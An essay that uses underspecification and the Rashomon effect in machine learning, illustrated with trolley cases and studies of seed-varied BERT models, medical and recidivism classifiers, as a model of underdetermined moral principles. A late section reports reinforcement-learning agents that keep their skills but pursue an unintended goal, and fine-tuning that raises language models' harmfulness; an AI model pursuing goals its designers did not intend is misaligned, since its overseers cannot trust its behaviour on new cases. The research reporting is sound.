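# Underspecification and the Rashomon effect in machine learning as a model for underdetermined moral principles

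## What does it mean for a set of verdicts to leave the principle open?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. To build a program that recognises skin cancer, engineers collect photographs that doctors have already labelled. A training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those labels, so the engineers don't have to write down what a cancerous mole looks like. The program can then apply the rule to photographs no doctor has examined.

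Many different rules usually reproduce the labels about equally well, and they can disagree about the next photograph. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

Much of moral philosophy works in a similar way. Philosophers start from judgments about particular cases, look for a general principle that agrees with them, and apply it to cases where opinion is divided or missing. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, the psychologist Greene (2016) describes the hope that a principle that accounts for our judgments about runaway trolleys, the best-known family of test cases, might guide us in medicine, war and the design of self-driving cars. If many principles agree with the same judgments, philosophers face the same problem as engineers. This raises the questions of how large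 the problem is and whether anything engineers have tried against it would help in ethics.

### Models, tests and principles

A training procedure takes a set of examples, called training data, and produces a model. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cancer" or "not cancer". The model is a rule that returns a prediction for any input of the right kind. In the simplest case, its error is the share of examples it gets wrong.

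A model could score well by memorising its training data, so engineers keep back some examples, the held-out test set, and measure the error there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good test score is evidence about average performance on further data from the same source. If the hospital buys a different camera, the new photographs will differ from the old ones, and the test score may no longer be a guide to how well the model performs. Such a difference between training inputs and later inputs is called distribution shift.

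Training also involves arbitrary choices, such as the starting values of the model's weights and the order of the training examples. A single number, the random seed, determines these choices. Running the same procedure on the same data with two different seeds will generally produce two different models.

A moral verdict is a judgment that a particular act in a particular case is permissible or forbidden. A principle is a general rule that gives verdicts on cases, including cases nobody has judged yet. Verdicts correspond to labels in machine learning, and principles correspond to models. Fit is how well a model or principle reproduces the labels or verdicts that people used to build it.

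### The Rashomon set and underspecification

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the Rashomon effect a precise form. Choose a class H of models, for example all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(h) be the error of a model h, let h∗ be the model in H with the lowest error, and choose a small tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every h in H for which

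L(h) ≤ L(h∗) + ε.

If the best model gets 10% of examples wrong and the tolerance ε is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an error of 11% or less. Someone has to choose both the tolerance and the class. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a loss of 1 to 3% in accuracy as a typical tolerance. A different class gives a different set. Listing every member is usually impossible for realistic classes, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, but it can be done by hand for the small moral example below. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when members of the set give conflicting predictions for the same input.

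Underspecification is a related idea, easily confused with this one. D'Amour and colleagues call a whole training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with equally good test performance. This causes problems when those models behave differently away from the training data. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) lists the parts of the procedure as the data and their preparation, the model class, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the validation method. A Rashomon set, by contrast, is defined by a model class, an error measure, some data and a tolerance, even if nobody trains a model. So a large Rashomon set does not by itself make a procedure underspecified in this sense. A procedure that broke every tie by a fixed rule would return the same model each time, though the rule might be a bad one.

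D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they already suspect, and one diagnostic model relied heavily on the ink. Because the ink predicts the label in such data, the most accurate model has to use it, and retraining with a new seed should produce the same fault. With underspecification, copies of a model that differ only in their seed and have equal test scores fail in different ways or to different degrees, because the data contain too little information to separate a sound rule from an unsound one. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, the equation x + y = 10 does not determine the value of x.

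### Two verdicts, four rules

The moral counterpart needs only two cases. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts, and saving them kills one person. In the switch case, the agent hits a switch that sends the trolley onto a side-track, where it kills one person. In the footbridge case, the agent pushes a man off a bridge into the trolley's path, and the trolley kills him and stops. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, report that most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. The data here are those majority judgments, that hitting the switch is permissible and pushing the man is forbidden.

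The cases differ in at least two ways. First, the man on the bridge saves the five by being hit, so his death is a means to the rescue, whereas the death of the person on the side-track is a side effect. Second, the cases differ in what Greene and colleagues call personal force, which an agent uses when his own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim, as when he pushes someone with his hands or a pole. Opening a trap door under someone does not count, because gravity supplies the force.

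The switch case has neither feature and the push has both. If we treat each feature as either present or absent, exactly four rules fit the two verdicts. These rules give different verdicts on cases that have one feature without the other.

| Rule | Switch (neither) | Trap door (means, no force) | Collision (force, not means) | Push (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid if means | permit | forbid | permit | forbid |
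| Forbid if force | permit | permit | forbid | forbid |
| Forbid if both | permit | permit | permit | forbid |
| Forbid if either | permit | forbid | forbid | forbid |

No other rules fit the verdicts. A rule over two yes/no features is a list of four answers, one for each column. The verdicts fix two of these answers and leave the other two free, which allows four combinations. In each of the middle columns, two rules forbid and two permit.

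The middle columns correspond to cases that Greene and colleagues presented to people. In one, the agent uses a remote switch to open a trap door and drop the man onto the track. In the other, the agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch in time, and knocks a man to his death on the way. In this second case, the man's death contributes nothing to the rescue, but the agent's muscular force causes it.

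All four rules could look equally good for a long time. Suppose that 98 of every 100 cases are ordinary switches or pushes, one is a trap-door case and one is a collision, and that the correct principle is "forbid if means". Then "forbid if both" and "forbid if either" are each wrong once in 100 cases, and "forbid if force" is wrong twice. With a tolerance of 2%, all four rules are in the Rashomon set, and a held-out test of thirty cases would more often than not include neither rare kind. Now suppose the railway fits trap doors to its bridges, so that half of the new cases are trap-door cases and the other half are switches and pushes. "Forbid if means" and "forbid if either" are still right every time, but the other two rules are now wrong half the time, and no one could have told from the earlier record which pair to trust.

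### Judging the remaining cases

The natural response is to collect the missing verdicts, and Greene and colleagues did something close to this. They gave each of 366 people one of four dilemmas, one for each combination of the two features, and asked how acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. The case with both features averaged 4.98, while the other three averaged between 5.85 and 6.25, without significant differences among them. Of the four rules, "forbid if both" fits these results best, although an average rating is not a verdict and 4.98 is far from a ban.

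The result is also not quite stable. When the same researchers reanalysed 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, they found that using harm as a means lowered people's approval even without personal force, though by less. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found that personal force lowered approval in every cultural cluster. The evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive on whether personal force interacts with intention, which would distinguish "forbid if both" from "forbid if force".

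Even if everyone agreed on all four cases and "forbid if both" were the only rule left, the principle would still be open, because the cases have other features in common. For instance, none of them involves a victim who consented to die. Adding consent as a third yes/no feature gives eight possible cases. The existing verdicts cover the four without consent, and the four with consent are unjudged. Each of those could go either way, so 2^4 = 16 three-feature rules fit every verdict so far. One ignores consent. Another permits pushing the man if he consents. A third, which nobody would defend, forbids the switch only if the victim consents.

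Consent is an invented addition here, but the trolley experiments also suggest that two features are too few. People also judged a "loop" case, where the side track curves back to the main line and the body of the one person on it stops the trolley. As in the trap door case, the death is used as a means, without personal force. The loop case had an average rating of about 5.9, while two versions of the trap door case averaged 5.0 and 5.1. Greene acknowledges that his two factors do not explain the gap. He and his colleagues had earlier speculated that dropping a man onto the tracks counts as an additional intentional harm. If so, the table needs another column for that feature.

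Someone must also decide which features each case has. Greene and colleagues mention the argument that even the death of the man on the footbridge is a side effect, since strictly the agent only needs his body to stop the trolley and would be happy for him to survive. A philosopher who accepts that argument fills in the table differently but has the same two verdicts.

### The general count

With d yes/no features there are 2^d distinct cases. If people have judged n of them, and a rule may give any answer it likes on the rest, then

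2^(2^d − n)

rules fit all the verdicts. The exponent is simply the number of unjudged cases.

| Features | Distinct cases | Possible rules | Cases judged | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | 12 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 12 | about 4.4 × 10^304 |

Twelve agreed verdicts on cases with five features leave 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible rules, even though five features is modest for a moral theory and twelve verdicts would be a respectable body of evidence. With ten features, there are more possible rules than electrons in the observable universe, which is the figure *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) uses to illustrate the Rashomon effect.

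The fitting rules also divide evenly over any unjudged case. Each can be paired with a rule that gives the opposite answer on that case and the same answer everywhere else, so the paired rule fits the verdicts too. Exactly half of the fitting rules therefore forbid the act and half permit it, with 524,288 on each side in the five-feature example. A new verdict eliminates half of the rules, and those left divide evenly over the next unjudged case. After 31 verdicts out of 32, two rules remain, and they give opposite answers on the last case.

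Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version, a No Free Lunch theorem that holds for any number of possible labels. If verdicts came in three kinds (forbidden, permissible, obligatory), the two trolley verdicts would leave nine rules instead of four. On each open case, three of the nine would give each answer.

They also show that two respectable methods do not help on their own. A statistician who starts by treating all rules as equally probable, and updates correctly on each observation, still assigns equal probability to every answer on an unseen case. Testing on held-out data does not help either. Suppose a philosopher builds a principle from eight of the twelve verdicts and checks it against the other four. Of the 2^24 rules that fit the eight, one in sixteen passes the check. These are the same 1,048,576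 rules that fit all twelve verdicts, and they are still evenly divided on the twenty unjudged cases. The check is worth doing, but it eliminates no more rules than using all twelve verdicts from the start.

### How learners break the tie

The count includes an enormous number of silly rules, such as one that forbids pushing except when exactly two of the other three features are present. Nobody seriously considers such a principle, so we shouldn't treat the count as a measure of how uncertain a sensible person ought to be. But the silly rules fit every verdict, so anyone who rejects them must do so for a reason other than the verdicts.

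Machine-learning researchers call that ground an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one of the hypotheses that fit its data over the others. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the definition to a 1980 paper by Mitchell, who argued that agreement with the examples is never enough to pick one generalisation. Every learner that does better than chance on unseen cases has such a bias, which can take two forms.

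One way to narrow the choice is to restrict the class of rules. With five features, only twelve of the roughly four billion possible rules depend on at most one feature, and a handful of verdicts will usually leave one or none of them. But the class may not contain the right rule. If the right rule is "forbid if both", no single-feature rule is correct, however many verdicts come in. A small class also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In the trolley example, the restriction leaves "forbid if means" and "forbid if force", which contradict each other on both open cases.

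The other form is to allow every rule but rank them. For example, a common method for building decision trees can represent any yes/no rule but favours small trees. Most people find a preference for simple rules reasonable, in ethics as in science. Ebtekar and colleagues use a small arithmetical example to show how much we assume in preferring them. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range, and we know that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone says that it sends 0 to 0, because the simplest rule returns each number unchanged. But the formula x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also matches all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. The simple rule is one of 361 straight-line functions, and the cubic is one of 361 functions that start with x³ − 4x², so the size of its class gives no reason to think the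 simple rule was less likely to match by luck. The cubic's class looks contrived, but that judgement doesn't come from the three observations.

Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, as the same authors point out, a difficulty close to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". "Forbid if both" takes more words than "forbid if force" because English has no everyday word for using someone's body by pushing him. If it had one, "forbid if both" would be a one-feature rule like the others. Past success does not settle which preference to adopt either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their counting argument to whole learning problems instead of single cases, and again find that the earlier problems fit equally well with every possible answer to the next one.

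This does not make all biases equally good. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that a choice can be biased relative to the data alone but well founded relative to everything else the chooser knows. A philosopher who treats the victim's shoe size as irrelevant presumably has good reasons, even if none of them is a trolley verdict. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a bias towards rules that are short to state given all the information the learner already has.

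A training procedure also tends to produce some models rather than others in ways that nobody intended. D'Amour and colleagues mention the scheme for setting the starting weights and the schedule of step sizes, which engineers choose to make training run smoothly. These choices can change what the model does on new inputs without changing its test score. If the procedure responds only to the test score, it returns an arbitrary model from those that score about equally well, even when a model with the right structure is available.

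## What have experiments found about equally accurate models?

Researchers usually can't list the whole Rashomon set for real data, so they build several models with nearly equal test scores and look for differences between them.

### Thirty variables, five places

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave the example of a statistician who has measured 30 variables and wants to predict some quantity with an equation that uses only five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Statisticians usually keep the equation with the lowest error, but many others will generally have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations as an illustration. Only variable 8 appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

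Breiman's main worry was that anyone who wanted to know which variables matter would get three different answers. He complained that medical journals accepted a standard survival model without asking whether another model that fitted equally well would lead to a different conclusion.

When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3% of the data and built a new decision tree, the new tree could look quite different but have almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

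These examples compare what the models contain, so they don't show how much the predictions would differ on a new kind of input. Two equations with different variables can give similar answers as long as those variables rise and fall together. Later experiments measured the predictions directly.

### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model already trained on a large body of text. Researchers can fine-tune it for a particular task by training it further on labelled examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". All the copies started from the same BERT weights and used the same training data, MNLI. They differed only in the starting weights of the small final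 layer that outputs the answer and in the order of the examples.

Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples from the same source. The copies also gave similar individual answers, with two copies agreeing on 93.1% of the 9,815 sentence pairs on average. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test called HANS, which targets shortcuts. In the training data, a sentence tends to imply another one made of the same words, so a model can score well by checking for shared words and ignoring who did what to whom. HANS includes pairs for which this gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, where guessing would score 50%, the worst copy scored 0% and the best scored 66%.

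Across seeds, the copies' scores were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of example in HANS. In the sixth, where a shortcut based on shared words fails, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. Some runs therefore relied on the shortcut less than others, but none had mastered the grammar, since even the best were not far above chance on a distinction that people find easy.

The copies also seem to fall into two kinds, rather than just varying from worse to better. If training error is the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible setting of the weights, then training is a walk downhill. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that made some use of sentence structure ended up in one valley, and those that relied on shared words in another.

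An earlier experiment, which McCoy and colleagues mention as background, is even closer to the trolley table. The researchers trained 100 networks of each of six types on an artificial training set that was compatible with two generalisations. Some types adopted the same generalisation in every run. With other types, some runs strongly favoured one generalisation and some strongly favoured the other. So whether the seed matters depends on the type of network as well as the data.

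### From epidemics to hospital records

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in several fields. They usually retrained a model several times with a small arbitrary change, confirmed that the ordinary test scores stayed nearly equal, and then ran a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to show differences that an ordinary test set doesn't reveal.

Their first example needs no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. It has two unknown quantities: β, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D, the average number of days for which someone stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

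dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. This fits a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10, since 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and equally well one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, since 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is about 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is 30% for the first disease and less than 5% for the second. A city of a million people couldn't tell from the early data whether to prepare its hospitals for 300,000 simultaneous infections or about 45,000.

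D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so the model was certain to be right. They kept the early data and the fitting method fixed and varied only the initial guess for D. The resulting forecasts differed widely, including two that fit the early data identically but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as studies of how the virus develops in patients, to estimate D independently.

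They also analysed a simple neural network mathematically. Two versions with different random weights in the first layer had indistinguishable error on ordinary inputs. But for each version, some small shift in the inputs roughly tripled its error while hardly affecting the other's.

Breiman's problem of choosing variables also arises in genetics, where many variants occur together so reliably that a model can use one as a stand-in for its neighbours. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The models performed about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their performance varied much more on people whom the study classed as non-British, and a model's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation).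 The standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British group and no better on the other.

The larger experiments used neural networks of the kind companies use in products. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, all starting from one model pretrained on a much bigger set of images. The stress tests included ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, such as heavy pixelation. For language, they trained BERT from scratch with five different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task.

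| Models | What varied | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 classifiers | Seed | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT classifiers | Fine-tuning seed and scheme for starting weights | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
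| 100 BERT models that rate how similar two sentences are | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERT models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the gender balance of occupations from 0.26 to 0.51 |

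The researchers give figures for four kinds of damage, and the image rows show the one with the widest spread. Changes in brightness produced standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Accuracy on undamaged photographs had no clear relation to accuracy on damaged ones, so an engineer could not have used it to pick the more robust classifiers in advance.

Another stress test, ObjectNet, consists of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs in the relevant categories and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because the copies were right on only 26% of the ObjectNet photographs, and models that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree.

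The gender figures in the table measure how much a model relies on a shortcut. In the similarity task, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and checked whether a model's ratings followed the actual share of women in each occupation in the United States. Some models followed it closely and others much less, though their ordinary scores hardly differed. So a model could do well on the task without learning the stereotype, but the training procedure did not prevent models from learning it. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the result, so a team that starts from someone else's pretrained model inherits the effect of whichever pretraining seed was used.

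The five pretrained BERTs also differed on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes in language models. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the sentence-implication experiment, scores on the main MNLI test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but scores on HANS and most of the other stress tests varied considerably more.

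The evidence from medicine is more uneven. In one study, researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of photographs from that camera does not easily explain the whole difference. Two copies gave about equally reliable risk estimates on the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

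A similar experiment with ten models for diagnosing skin conditions gave a weaker result. Accuracy for some skin types varied more between models than overall accuracy did, but sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four skin types tested. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, and four independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

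The hospital-record study used data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. The versions differed little on the ordinary test, scoring from 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure that combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

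Hospitals tend to run routine blood tests in the morning and extra tests on patients who worry the staff. A model can therefore use the timing of a test as a clue to risk, although the timing reflects the hospital's habits as well as the patient's kidney function. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between versions of the model. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, the changes altered some decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital could not tell from a network's test score how much it relied on the timing of tests.

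All these spreads probably understate how much equally accurate models can differ. As D'Amour and colleagues note, the experiments mostly changed only the random seed, while engineers make many other arbitrary choices that could also matter.

### Are the differences just luck?

Test scores also vary by chance, because a test set is only a sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) examined how much of the variation between seeds comes from this sampling. Its main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 60,000 training runs for each of four lengths of training. At the longest length, the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst, which looks like a real difference in quality.

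Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were on average only 0.02 percentage points better than the typical run on the second, so nearly all their advantage had been luck. A simple model that treats each run's mistakes as independent, like tosses of weighted coins, predicted a standard deviation in accuracy between runs of 0.145 percentage points. The actual figure was 0.149.

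This is a good objection to treating a small gap in test scores as evidence that one seed is better. It also suggests that well-trained copies are about equally good on ordinary inputs, which makes the stress-test results more striking. Jordan found that the differences between runs are genuine under distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues had come to a similar conclusion with their image classifiers. The variation on ordinary ImageNet photographs was about what random errors would produce, but the variation on ObjectNet was too large for that.

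Models with equal average accuracy can also disagree about individual cases, even without any distribution shift. Of Jordan's fully trained networks, 36.2% classified one CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. The random seed determined whether a network classified those photographs correctly, although it made almost no difference to average accuracy.

### Larger and newer models

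D'Amour and colleagues used a version of BERT with 340 million adjustable weights, which is small by current standards. The evidence so far does not show that larger models trained on more data give the same answers where equally accurate smaller ones differ, though they might.

Early evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether larger models vary less between copies. BiT was larger than ResNet-50 and was trained on far more images. Its copies varied less on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 2.4 for ResNet-50. But they varied more when the contrast changed (1.9 points compared with 0.8) and on ObjectNet (0.5 compared with 0.2). All the BiT copies shared one pretraining run, so the comparison omits any variation that a new pretraining seed would have added. In Jordan's fine-tuning results, the smaller version of BERT showed little genuine variation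 between runs on ordinary inputs, while the larger version showed a significant amount, apparently because its fine-tuning was unstable.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports a much bigger experiment, on 278 small language models that differed only in their random seed. The models were trained on artificial statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and had to work out the geography without seeing the coordinates. At the end of pretraining, their losses, a measure of prediction error, were within 5% of each other.

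Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions combined cities from both groups. The median model got 89% of questions like those in training right, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Choosing the models with the lowest pretraining loss would not have helped much, because only two of the best 27 by that measure were among those 15.

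Further experiments traced the differences to each model's internal map of the cities. Yang and Park trained a poor model to imitate a good one's outputs on the original kind of text. The two models then agreed slightly more often on such text, but the poor model generalised no better, and its accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at 7%. When the researchers made two poor models copy the good one's internal map instead, accuracy rose to 28% and 27%.

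Yang and Park also tested Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They used two sizes, each with ten public versions that differ only in their seed. After fine-tuning on separate facts about invented people, cities and countries, the models had to combine two facts to answer a question. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the models with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% for those with 410 million. The larger models did better, but the gap between their best and worst seeds was about twice as wide. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and Yang and Park say they do not know whether their results hold at much larger scale.

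There is little evidence from bigger models, partly because fine-tuning them is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for this reason. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports three runs each for two versions of the Qwen3 language model, with 8 and 14 billion weights. For one of the training methods, standard deviations on general-knowledge, mathematics and programming tests were between 0.3 and 0.8 points. These small deviations may not mean that the models would behave alike on other tests, since the 100 BERTs also had stable scores on ordinary tests and these benchmarks were not designed to expose a shortcut.

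*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of a language model, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the 3.4-point margin that a test of 1,000 questions implies. This is a somewhat different problem, because models whose ordinary scores vary that much are not equally accurate.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether language models produce harmful answers after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. In the most extreme case, five runs of a Llama model with about a billion weights had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every model in the experiment more harmful, and the seed affected only how much.

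### When every seed learns the same wrong goal

The models described so far learned from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Several goals can fit the same rewards, just as several rules can fit the same labels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this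 goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend.

A raw score can make the failure look like partial success. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could simply reflect the standard agent's greater skill at staying alive. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent never compared two possible goals, because training gave it no reason to represent the feature that distinguishes them.

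Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it everywhere. Varying the location was less effective in a maze game, where the agent had to find cheese that was originally always in the top right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a small region around the corner, the agent still relied on location, and it stopped only once the region was quite large. In both games, the designers had to know which feature to vary.

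In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training rewards favoured shape over colour, though designers who wanted lines might call choosing the gem a mistake.

Unlike the BERT copies, the agents in these experiments behaved consistently across seeds. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the learner's inductive biases make some goals easier to acquire than others. An engineer who trained a second BERT might have noticed that it disagreed with the first about doctors and lawyers, but a second CoinRun agent would have run past the coin just like the first. Models that perform equally well on familiar inputs can therefore behave differently on new ones depending on the seed, but agreement between models trained from different seeds does not show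 that they have learned the intended rule.

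## How is the disagreement measured, and what makes it larger or smaller?

The experiments with random seeds compared models that training happened to produce. Other equally accurate models might disagree more, so researchers have also developed measures that cover the whole Rashomon set.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline, the model an organisation would normally use, and compare it with every rival in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one rival contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single rival contradicts it. For n cases x₁ to xₙ, with h₀ as the baseline and h as any member of the set,

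ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. For ambiguity, a different rival can supply the contradiction in each case, while for discrepancy one rival has to supply them all.

Suppose "forbid if both" is the baseline for the four trolley cases, and "forbid if means" and "forbid if force" are its rivals. The baseline forbids only the push. "Forbid if means" contradicts it on the trap door, and "forbid if force" contradicts it on the collision, so ambiguity is 2/4. Each rival contradicts the baseline on only one case, so discrepancy is 1/4.

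Discrepancy depends on the baseline and the list of rivals. If "forbid if means" is the baseline, "forbid if force" contradicts it on both open cases, so discrepancy rises to 2/4. It also rises to 2/4 if "forbid if both" remains the baseline and the rivals include "forbid if either", because that rule forbids both open cases. Ambiguity is 2/4 in all of these comparisons.

The measured disagreement also depends on the mix of cases. In the example where 98 of every 100 cases are ordinary switches and pushes, the original three rules have an ambiguity of 2% and a discrepancy of 1%. If half of the cases involve trap doors and the rest are ordinary, both figures are 50%.

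### A court's choice of model

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to models that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. One of their data sets came from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. The models were linear classifiers, which add or subtract points for features such as age and criminal record and predict rearrest if the total is high enough. The best one got 32.7% of the training cases wrong, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

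With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. This means that 44% of defendants would get a different prediction from at least one model that was almost as accurate as the baseline, and a court could change the prediction for 17% of defendants by switching to one particular model of this kind. For one defendant, the baseline predicted rearrest, while a rival model with the same training and test error predicted no rearrest.

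Across eight data sets, ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. For predictions of violent crime, it also differed between groups, at 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

Marx and colleagues also proved a limit on discrepancy. When two models give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree more often than their error rates added together. If the baseline's error is R and a rival's is at most R + ε, then

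discrepancy ≤ 2R + ε.

For the rearrest data, the limit on discrepancy is 66.4%, far above the actual 17%. Ambiguity has no such limit, as Marx and colleagues show with an artificial dataset. It has two yes/no features and 25 cases of each combination, and the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier can't represent that rule. The four best ones each get a different combination wrong, so any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 cases. Discrepancy is 50%, exactly the limit, but ambiguity is 100%.

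The limit applies only to cases with known answers. The trolley rules make no mistakes on the switch and the push, so R and ε are both zero and the rules can't disagree there. They still disagree on the other two cases, and the proof doesn't limit how much. For moral principles, then, the figures are informative only if they include cases nobody has judged.

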